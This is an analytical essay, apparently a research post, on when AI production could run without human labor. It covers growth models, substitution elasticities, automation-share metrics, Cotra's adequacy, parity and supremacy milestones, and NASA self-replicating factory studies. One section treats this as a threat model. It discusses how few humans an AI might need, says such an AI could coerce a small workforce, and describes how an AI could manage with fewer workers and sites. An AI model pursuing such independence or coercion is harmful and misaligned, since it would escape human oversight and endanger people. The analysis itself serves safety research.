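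Extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. In the banking example, σ was very high even though in-person work was essential. Human work could also turn out not to be essential where σ is low. Suppose σ is 0.5 for nearly all production, but machines can also run a crude process without people that adds 0.1% to normal output. That addition would be too small to show up in any study of wages and machinery. Yet output without people would be 0.1% of normal instead of zero, and the sector would have reached what Cotra calls adequacy.

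We can learn more about what happens at zero human labor by asking what would fail if people left today. If σ were 2 throughout the AI production chain and machines did a third of the tasks, AI would keep about 11% of its output without people. In fact, it would keep almost nothing once the grid and the backup generators stopped. So one or more of the tasks people still do are essential, at least until someone has time to adapt the equipment.

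This does not show that every task is essential. A single σ makes either all tasks essential or none, but a real production chain almost certainly has both essential and inessential tasks. Somebody has to respond to critical alarms at a coal plant, but the plant would run for years even if nobody repainted its offices. The first premise is therefore probably false as stated. Dependence could still end abruptly, but it would end when the last essential task is automated rather than the last human task, and so probably earlier than the threshold claim implies.

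### Comfort and upkeep

Many human tasks are important only because people want what they produce. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. His examples of supplementary work include the arts, hospitality and customer support, while his bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Although the distinction is about growth, AI systems also wouldn't need most of his supplementary work to keep themselves running. If there were no people, they also wouldn't need one of his bottlenecks, feeding and sheltering people.

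Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, that his production function combines two steps, in which tasks produce goods and goods then make consumers better off. Some tasks are hard to automate only because of the second step. Machines can't easily replace athletes, for instance, because audiences care about human effort and achievement. Thompson and colleagues argue that unlimited growth may require automating only a sufficient subset of tasks. AI's survival without people would likewise require automating only the tasks that maintain it, which include making chips but not professional sport.

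Excluding tasks that only serve human comfort shortens the list, but the remaining tasks are probably harder to substitute for one another, because consumers' ability to switch products no longer helps. The σ for AI upkeep is therefore probably lower than estimates for the whole economy, although nobody seems to have measured it.

### Time to adjust

Substitution also takes time. A power plant that relies on operators to clear its alarms will need them tomorrow, whatever happens to wages. Over several years, its owner could install automatic controls, and over longer periods engineers could redesign the process to eliminate the task. So σ is usually higher in the long run than in the short run.

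Whether the short-run or long-run σ matters more depends on how quickly people leave. If they all vanished at once, as in Cotra's test, the AI would at first have to manage with the machines already in place, so the short-run σ would determine whether it survived long enough to adapt. If companies replaced people gradually over decades, the long-run σ would be more relevant, and fewer of today's human tasks would be essential.

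However, long-run estimates such as the one by Knoblach and colleagues come from economies in which people designed, built and installed the new equipment when wages rose. AI systems that suddenly lost all human help would have to do that work themselves, using only the robots they already had.

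## What growth models say happens when the last task is automated

In several models of economic growth, the limited supply of people holds output back until machines take over the last human task. Machines can then build more machines, and growth can accelerate without limit. The same models often lead to a different conclusion about how much output would remain without people, so the change in growth alone does not establish the threshold claim.

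### From Zeira's model to weak links

Much of this work goes back to a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), restate it in terms of tasks. People do each task until it is automated, and then capital does it instead. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is exactly 1, so total output is

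Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labor, Z is the level of technology, and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. If technology improves at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α). With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 10% when they do nine-tenths and 100% when they do 99%.

In Zeira's model, growth takes off well before the last task is automated, but the economy remains just as dependent on people. Even if it doubled every year and machines did 99% of the work, production would stop completely if the people left.

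The model predicts that growth and capital's share of income rise as automation spreads, but both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore set σ below 1. Automated goods then become so cheap that spending on them need not rise, even as machines make more kinds of them. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it. Growth settles at a steady rate, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they do are essential and scarce.

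With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes only if machines take over every task. In their model, automating all production makes the growth rate rise forever, and automating all research can make income infinite by some date. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the second result means growth would speed up until it hit some limit the model leaves out.

At σ = 1, income can become infinite by a fixed date even if machines do only half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. People do the other half, so output would be zero without them right up to that date.

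### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti extend this approach by letting people and machines compete for every task. Firms use whichever is cheaper, and machines improve faster than people do. Once firms have divided up the tasks, output is

Y = ((BK)^ρ + (AL)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. B measures how productive machines are across the tasks they do, and A measures the same for people. At their σ of 0.3, ρ is about −2.3. As machines multiply and improve, BK grows without limit, and because ρ is negative, (BK)^ρ shrinks to zero. The machines' tasks stop being weak links, and the outcome depends on what is left for people.

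If machines can never do some tasks, the human term remains and output ends up equal to AL. Growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of such work include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. To keep running, AI systems would need somebody to do the wiring but not the care.

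If machines eventually do every task, the human term disappears and output is BK, where K is the capital stock and B is output per unit of capital. More machines then produce more output, some of which is invested in more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output and that 5% of capital wears out each year, so capital grows at 0.2B − 0.05. At their starting value of B, 0.4, capital grows 3% a year. It would grow 11% a year if machines became twice as productive, and 27% if they became four times as productive. Growth keeps accelerating as long as machines keep improving.

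In an intermediate case, people's share of the tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth can then be steady or explosive, depending on how fast the share shrinks.

| Long-run case | Growth | Output if people left |
|---|---|---|
| People always do some tasks | Slows to the rate at which people improve | Zero |
| People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Steady or explosive | Zero |
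| Machines eventually do every task | Explosive | Above zero, even before machines take over the last task |

The last column follows from the equations in Jones and Tonetti's paper but does not appear there. In the intermediate case, machines are worse at tasks later in the list. With the paper's numbers, they get worse so steeply that no allocation of machines across the tasks would produce any output.

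In the full-automation case, machines can do every task from the start, and people do the hardest ones only because they are cheaper than machines. If the people left, firms could use machines for those tasks and still produce something, though perhaps very little.

Output also does not jump when the last task is automated. Jones and Tonetti show that firms automate a task exactly when machines cost the same as workers, so the switch itself adds no output. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows as fast as machines improve.

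However, any machine in the model can switch to any task immediately. A real excavator can't repair a power line, and someone has to build a robot that can. If machines couldn't switch tasks, output without people would stay at zero until machines were in place for every essential task, as in the threshold claim.

### When growth would take off

Jones and Tonetti simulate future economic growth with two sets of numbers. In the slow version, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, which is the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration.

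In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

In the slow version, all three long-run cases look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist could not tell from growth statistics in that period whether machines would ever take over the last task. The economist could also learn almost nothing from them about dependence on human labor, because the cases differ completely in how much output would remain without people.

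The intermediate case shows most clearly that growth can speed up while output still depends on human labor. In the slow version, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although the transition takes a very long time. In the fast version, growth explodes, but people still do a few tasks at every date before the explosion, and output without them would be zero.

None of these figures is precise. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback from ideas to automation and back to ideas in a single number. In the intermediate case, growth settles at a steady rate if this number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The number is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. If it were 0.90 in the slow version, long-run growth would be 9% instead of 19%. Their approximate formula also suggests that raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, would raise the slow version's number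 from about 1 to about 1.3, and growth would explode.

The estimated gain in income by 2060 also fell from 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft to 13% in the March draft. In January they warned that their numbers would change, mainly because ChatGPT had estimated how fast tasks were automated, and the March draft still relies on ChatGPT for this. The overall pattern has changed less than the numbers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

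### One human task in twenty

A simple example shows how much growth is possible before the last task is automated. Suppose production takes 20 equally important tasks, with the same number of people working on each. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of each. One worker in 20 stays on the last task.

The 19 automated tasks drop out of the CES formula, which leaves

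Y = (X^ρ/20)^(1/ρ) = 20^(σ/(1−σ)) × X

where X is the amount of the last task, starting at 1. At σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold. If the people who used to do the other 19 tasks all move to the last one, X rises to 20 and output rises by a further factor of 20, to about 72 times its original level.

| σ | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers join the last task | Nobody does the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
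| Near 0 | No change | 20-fold | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold | 0 |

Estimates of the gain from partial automation differ partly because they make different assumptions about whether freed workers move to other work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by only about 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which automating half of all inputs adds 19%, which matches the formula when σ is 0.2. Jones and Tonetti's estimate assumes that nothing else changes. If the office workers moved to physical work and doubled the labor available for it, their formula would give a gain of about 48%. This gain is still modest because many weak links would remain.

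Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses the same reasoning in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that a few unautomated tasks would not matter much, because people freed from all the others could do them. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks we would probably have worked out how to automate the rest by then.

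The 20-fold ceiling applies when σ is near 0, meaning that tasks can barely substitute for one another. The ceiling is higher at any larger σ below 1.

The 20-fold ceiling assumes that every worker can do the last task, which may well be last because it takes unusual skill. If only a quarter of the workforce could learn it, the ceiling would be five-fold. The figure also assumes that "one in 20" means a twentieth of the work people do now. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do about 81% of the tasks in US private business. If people went from doing the remaining 19% of all tasks to doing 5%, each task would get only 3.8 times as many workers, and with σ near 0 output could grow only 3.8-fold.

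Binder also expects the last tasks to be automated in time, which is harder to assess. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, which would mean 20-fold growth in a little over four years. The incentive to automate the last task would be enormous, since nearly all income would go to the people doing it. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make even very expensive robots profitable, so a machine that could do the task at any finite cost would probably come into use. But engineers might not invent such a machine within four years, however high wages rise.

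Binder's argument therefore mostly holds for growth. An industrial boom larger than any in history is possible even if one task in 20 still needs humans, but the boom would not reduce dependence on human labor. At the 20-fold ceiling, the entire workforce would be doing the one task that machines couldn't, and if those people left, the enlarged economy would stop just as today's would.

### What the critics dispute

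Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion on every task, so the hardest task always stays equally far behind the others. Coey expects companies to aim research at whatever is holding them back. That seems right, and machines would then take over the last human tasks sooner.

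He also objects that the model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can't speed up its own improvement, and that it relies on decades of data from before AI could do much research. He suggests adding "digital workers" as a third way of doing tasks, alongside people and ordinary machines. Digital workers could raise growth a lot, but they would end dependence on human labor only if they could do every essential task, including repairs that require a body.

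Another of Coey's suggestions would raise growth without reducing dependence on human labor. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but Coey points out that people and AI often do a task together. If better AI kept making people more productive at the hardest tasks, those tasks would hold growth back less but would still need people. He acknowledges that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

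Some other models already cover part of this. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, links progress in computing power and algorithms to automation and the wider economy, and lets users change its assumptions online. Golub's objection to its fixed measure of complementarity between people and AI still applies. Its simulated economies also include human workers, so their growth paths don't show what would happen without workers.

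In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the main driver is data, which makes machines better at tasks they already do, helps them take over new ones and never wears out. Growth in the model explodes in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Strong complementarity alone therefore does not rule out an explosion if automation keeps spreading.

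The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes the numbers. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because the blogger thinks robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link.

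That is correct for dependence, since machines that can do every essential task will produce some output without people at any σ, but it is too strong for growth. Machines would still do some tasks much worse than others, and if σ is low, the tasks they do worst would limit output. Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030.

### Independence without an explosion

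AI could also become independent of people without any explosion in growth. Restrepo assumes that AI will one day be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Under these assumptions, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, but only because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Once the bottleneck work is automated, the contributions of people and computers add together instead of multiplying each other, so if the people left, the economy would lose only what they had been adding.

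In this model, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster by a constant factor if AI also does the research, so growth does not explode. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar result when production needs a fixed resource such as land. If land receives 5% of income, full automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold, but growth stays steady. If land is harder to replace with other inputs than this case assumes, growth eventually stops, even with full automation.

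Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make capital goods without people, but consumer goods still need human labor. The stock of machines then grows rapidly, while consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive. Nearly everything AI needs to maintain itself, from chips to power stations, is a capital good. AI might therefore be able to keep running without people while shops, schools and hospitals still depended on human staff.

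The change might not show up in wages either. Restrepo describes two possible transitions. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are scarce, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and workers' pay drops suddenly when AI takes over the last task that needs their skill. If computing power is scarce, some time can pass before it is worth using AI for a task it can already do, and wages change smoothly. In that case, people could still be paid to do the last essential task when AI becomes able to do it.

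The threshold for explosive growth is therefore different from the threshold for independence from human labor, and either could come first. An economy could grow 10 or 20% a year while still depending completely on a small number of people, and one growing at 3% might already have machines that could run their own supply chain.

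## Why the share of work automated is a poor gauge of independence

Growth statistics could look the same for 75 years whether or not machines will ever take over the last human task, so they are little help in judging how close AI is to independence. The automation share is the fraction of tasks, hours or output that machines handle. It is also a poor gauge if production stops without the remaining human tasks, because a high share is then compatible with almost any date for independence.

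Suppose machines do 990 of the 1,000 tasks in a production chain, and the chain produces nothing unless people do the other ten. If all ten require the same missing skill, such as feeling whether a connector is properly seated, a single advance in robotic hands could take the chain from 99% to 100% automated within a few years. If each task needs a different, unrelated advance and engineers manage one every five years, the chain will still need people for 50 years, even though it is at least 99% automated the whole time.

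Self-driving cars progressed slowly even after they could handle most situations. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee recalls that Waymo's software was handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that the time needed to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict. His figure measures driving situations rather than tasks, but in both cases the percentage doesn't show how hard the remainder is.

### From 33% to 81% of tasks

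Jones and Tonetti estimate the share of work in US private business that machines have taken over since 1950, and compare it with the share of income that goes to capital.

| Year | Tasks automated | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Between 1950 and 2000 the automated share of tasks more than doubled, and by that measure machines took over most of the economy. Yet capital's share of income fell slightly, because automated tasks became so cheap. Without people, output would have been about zero in all four years.

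The task figures are rough because they come from a language model. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimate how far machines did each one without human involvement at different dates. Every task counts equally, so fitting a windshield counts as much as assembling an engine. They also tested how their results would change if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate. Starting from 33% in 1950, the halved rate would put the automated share at about 64% in 2023.

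A bigger problem for judging independence is that the measure counts only tasks that existed in both 1950 and today. Jones and Tonetti treat a GPS-guided tractor as a new way to till the soil, which is sensible for studying growth. But the measure leaves out work that machines created, such as repairing computers. Machines could do every task on a 1950 list and still depend on people to keep them running.

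We can't infer a finishing date from the trend either. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, they would be doing 99% of tasks in about 170 years and would never reach 100%. At the 4.2% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry, reaching 99% would take about 70 years. Neither number is a forecast, because the pace could easily change.

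The share of work automated is a much better guide to growth than to independence. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth not due to added workers or capital. Automation accounted for most of a large rise in productivity without making production any less dependent on people.

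### What the percentage counts

The share also depends on whether we count tasks, hours or cost. Suppose a plant has ten tasks and 100 workers. Machines take over nine of the tasks, which used to occupy 60 workers, and the other 40 workers still do the tenth, which is repairs. The plant is 90% automated by tasks and 60% by the hours people used to work. If the 40 workers cost $4 million a year and the machines cost $1 million, machines account for only 20% of the cost.

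A plant's output can't be divided between its machines and the workers who repair them. The plant might lose 95% of its output without the machines, and it would lose 100% once the machines broke down and nobody repaired them. A company could truthfully advertise the plant as 90% automated. Percentages for real factories are hard to compare for the same reason.

Economists who study AI and jobs often use a similar percentage, called an exposure index. As *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, they divide a job into tasks, judge which ones AI can do, and take a weighted average. This method assumes that the effect on the job is proportional to the average. Gans and Goldfarb show that when tasks are complements, the index overstates job losses, because automating some tasks makes the others more valuable. They argue that researchers should look at the structure of the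 bottlenecks instead.

Their argument is about employment, but their model also shows that the share of tasks automated can be a badly misleading measure of dependence. In the earlier example of a job with four tasks, a firm rents machines only when they are worth the cost. The table compares the share of tasks the firm automates with the output it would lose if the worker left and it rented machines for all four tasks.

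| Machine quality (worker's original quality = 1) | Tasks automated | Output lost if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 4% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

With no automation, the firm could replace the worker almost perfectly, but machines cost too much to be worth renting. Once it automates half the tasks, the firm would lose far more without the worker, who has become very productive at the other half. The loss then falls from 50% to 25% even though the share of tasks automated stays the same. The table leaves out any wait for replacement machines, during which output would be zero.

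### AI-written code and the people who review it

AI companies combine a high share of automated work with a large human staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust.

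According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the next bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project goes only twice as fast. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, and estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

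AI's share of code can also be high because it includes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research guessed in an October 2025 post that, partly for this reason, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. That guess now looks somewhat low. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower.

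The effect on the company's overall progress is smaller. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

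Anthropic has also published an index that covers research as well as code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how much AI contributed to each kind of work. In August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work. It led 26%, meaning it did most of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

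So the automation share was over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on how much human involvement the definition of automation allows. The zero is the most relevant to independence, but it describes how Anthropic organized its work in August, not what the AI would have been able to do if the staff had left.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's adequacy is the first of three milestones about what happens when people leave. In her Planned Obsolescence post, she defines them for any sector of the economy:

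- **Adequacy** is the first point at which removing all the humans cuts output by less than 100%.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI systems would hurt more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the humans would increase output.

Farming has not reached even the first, since removing the humans would still cut output by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. Chess is past the last, because a human who teams up with a chess program can avoid making it lose only by agreeing with every move.

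The four-task job shows how far apart the milestones can be. At a machine quality of 2, removing the worker halves output, while removing the machines cuts it by 97%. The job is past adequacy and parity, but it won't reach supremacy until machine quality exceeds 4. The firm automates three-quarters of the tasks over most of the range between the first milestone and the last.

Cotra expects AI research to pass all three milestones before AI production, meaning the chips, power plants and other industries that AI runs on. When she wrote the post, she thought AI research was probably not yet adequate. She thought that if AI agents replaced every human researcher and engineer, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she wouldn't have been very surprised if they could already make slow progress. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years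 later, and supremacy within one more year.

The threshold claim is about adequacy in AI production, which a company could still lack after reaching supremacy in research. For example, an AI lab with no human staff would still stop if the people who run its power supply left.

Even "full automation" can be defined in a way that leaves people some work. Cotra once defined it for AI research as the point where firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure arbitrary and places this point somewhat beyond parity.

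Adequacy is a much better measure of independence than the share of work automated. But if the threshold claim is right, it provides no warning, and companies are unlikely to test for adequacy.

### How many people AI still needs

The number of people AI needs can change long before AI reaches adequacy. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole AI production chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI, and track that number over time. She and Lee don't know of a reliable current figure.

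The number of people an AI still needs matters for safety because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers. It would have much more trouble controlling tens of millions. The share of work automated doesn't distinguish these cases, because the number of people needed also depends on the size of the industry.

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a worker's job with specialized machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production. Suppose AI needs 30 million people today and machines take over 95% of the work each of them does. At the same level of production, AI would need 1.5 million people. If production then grew tenfold, it would need 15 million, half as many as today, even though machines would do 95% of the work.

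Cotra suggested that an AI civilization might run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks thousands is far too low because the remaining work would be spread across too many places. People would have to climb poles to replace cables, pull fiber through crawl spaces, and do the last few jobs at each mine. If a site needs one person there at all times, it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each to cover the 168 hours in a week. Ten thousand such sites would need at least 42,000 people, even if each person did very little work.

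Lee's point is strong for today's supply chain, but an AI planning to manage with few people could use fewer sites, accept slower repairs, and have one crew travel between sites.

Which workers to count is partly a matter of choice. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. The technicians also need food, so the count should probably include some farmers and the people who supply them.

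The number of people still needed also doesn't show how long AI would need them. If no robot could do their work, a thousand people would be as essential as ten million. A small number would make replacing them easier in one respect. Lee notes that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

### How specialized they have to be

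AI would depend less on particular people if anyone could do the remaining work. Lee doubts that anyone could in chipmaking. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Much of the knowledge is tacit, such as which settings prevent a certain fault on one particular machine.

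Cotra answers that companies will have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more intelligent AI may be able to work it out from textbooks and experiments. The second answer is weaker for an AI that has just lost its human workers, because it would have to experiment while its existing hardware wore out.

If AI acquired the knowledge, unskilled people could do the physical work. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse.

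*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note by the research group Forethought, describes AI-directed human labor as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion, before fully autonomous factories. Workers would wear sensors, and AI would give them advice in real time and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. It attributes roughly a doubling to more productive workers, a tripling to better-run organizations and another doubling to office workers who switch to manual jobs. Forethought presents these figures as rough guesses.

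An index of automated physical tasks might barely rise during this stage, since people would still do the physical work. But AI would no longer need their expertise and could replace any worker with almost any other. Workers who could once have stopped a chip plant by resigning would lose most of their individual leverage.

However, specialization is a poor guide to how many people are needed. In Forethought's scenario, AI makes human expertise unnecessary while the number of manual workers rises. If those workers all left, production would stop, just as it would today. Forethought expects robots to replace them gradually, leaving people only the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage.

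### Running time and the worst-covered task

How long AI could run without people is the easiest of these gauges to interpret, and for most systems today it is probably days. But running time can increase without any automation. For example, a data center that doubles its diesel supply can run longer on its generators. Even AI that could run for ten years on existing hardware might be no closer to making a chip.

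A fourth gauge is how well the machines already in place do the essential task they do worst. If they can't do that task at all, the chain isn't adequate, even if they do the other 999 perfectly. This gauge is close to what Gans and Goldfarb recommend, and it is probably the best guide to what still prevents independence. Engineers could also use it to decide where to direct their effort, which they can't do with an average.

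The share of work automated doesn't show how many tasks AI does nearly as badly as its worst one. Fixing the worst task achieves little if AI is almost as bad at 50 others. The share can also look reassuring when small errors multiply along a chain of tasks, as in O-ring production.

The gauge also requires a complete list of essential tasks, which nobody has for the AI production chain. The list could start with the official duties of people at TSMC or in a power station. But if Lee is right about tacit knowledge, workers also do things that aren't in any manual, and the task that automation covers least well could easily be one of those.

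## What self-replicating factory studies teach about the last few percent

Nobody has a complete list of the essential tasks in the AI production chain, but engineers have attempted a similar list for a simpler system, a factory that can build a copy of itself. Their central concept is closure, the share of the copy that the factory can make itself. A factory with 96% closure makes 96% of the copy, usually measured by weight, and imports the other 4%. Their designs are for the Moon, where every import is very expensive, so they have had to think hard about the last few percent.

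### From von Neumann's constructor to closure

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously how a machine could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his machine, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate. It then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The logic is sound, but the machine starts with ready-made parts, and how hard copying is depends on what those parts are. The NASA team imagined a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. So a robot that builds robots is impressive only if it starts from simple materials.

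A factory that starts from raw materials needs three kinds of closure:

- **Matter closure:** it can extract and shape all the materials and parts it needs.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power the work.
- **Information closure:** it can control every process without outside direction.

Engineers then ask whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make every kind of part still fails if it makes only half the ball bearings a copy needs, or if the copy would take a century.

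### A 100-ton factory on the Moon

NASA's interest came from a 1979 calculation. A working group considered how a 100-ton plant on the Moon could make a million tons of solar cells. The plant would need 6,000 years if it couldn't copy itself and less than 20 if it could, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a self-replicating lunar factory. Its 100-ton "seed", about 120 meters across, would turn lunar soil into 100 tons of its own components each year.

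| Subsystem | Work | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and paving robots | Dig and haul soil, melt it into foundation slabs | 16 |
| Chemical plant | Separates soil into useful elements and reagents | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Puts machines together and fixes them | 6–7 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Computer and navigation beacons | Control the factory and guide its robots | 3 |

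These add up to between 63 and 146 tons. The total excludes the equipment for making electronics, which the team separately estimated at 3 tons. That estimate looks very optimistic next to a modern chip plant.

The team called its numbers crude estimates and presented the design as a proof of principle. It proposed a series of demonstrations in which a robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. It expected the last step to be the hardest. NASA never funded the program.

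### Filling one gap can open another

To reach full closure, the NASA team proposed checking whether the factory could make each item in a design. Wherever it couldn't, engineers would add a machine that could. But the factory may be unable to make some of the new machine's parts, so engineers repeat the check until no gaps remain. They then go through the design once more to remove surplus machines.

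Whether this process ends depends on how many new parts each part requires. If making a part requires one or more new parts on average, the list grows forever. If it requires fewer than one, the list is finite but can still be very long. Suppose a design has 1,000 parts that the factory can't make. If each requires half a new part on average, engineers have to deal with 2,000 parts in total. If each requires 0.9, the total is 10,000.

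There is a good argument that the list of machines is finite, since all existing machines consist of a finite number of kinds of parts and one machine tool can make many kinds. The systems engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, offers US industry as proof that closure is possible, since US factories must have been able to produce more factories. Critics objected that this economy includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is reasonable, but US industry is still no evidence that machines could manage alone, because today a person can step in wherever a machine falls short.

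The same arithmetic could apply to human tasks. When a robot replaces a technician, people may have to do some of the work of making and repairing its motors and sensors. If ten human tasks remain and automating each one creates 0.9 new human tasks on average, engineers will have to automate 100 tasks before none are left. This is a problem for the second premise of the threshold claim, that the list of tasks never changes. Dependence could still end abruptly, but much later than a count of the remaining tasks suggests.

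### The last tenth of the materials

The NASA team also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it needs. For each element, the amount of soil per kilogram of finished machinery is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. The factory extracts the elements from the same soil one after another, so the element with the highest R determines how much soil it needs.

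Suppose the machinery is half iron and 1% copper, and the rest is aluminum, silicon and oxygen. The soil in the team's data is 13.2% iron, so about 4 kilograms of soil provide enough iron for a kilogram of machinery, and enough of everything else except copper. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so getting enough for the last 1% of that kilogram requires more than 700 kilograms of soil. The NASA design avoids this problem by using aluminum wiring.

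Freitas and Zachary (1981) compare three assumptions about what the factory consists of.

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of machinery at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of nonfuel resources, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US material consumption, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, the factory gets more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Freitas and Zachary conclude that importing the last 5 to 10% may be cheaper, and that a factory that must be fully independent should use as few scarce elements as possible.

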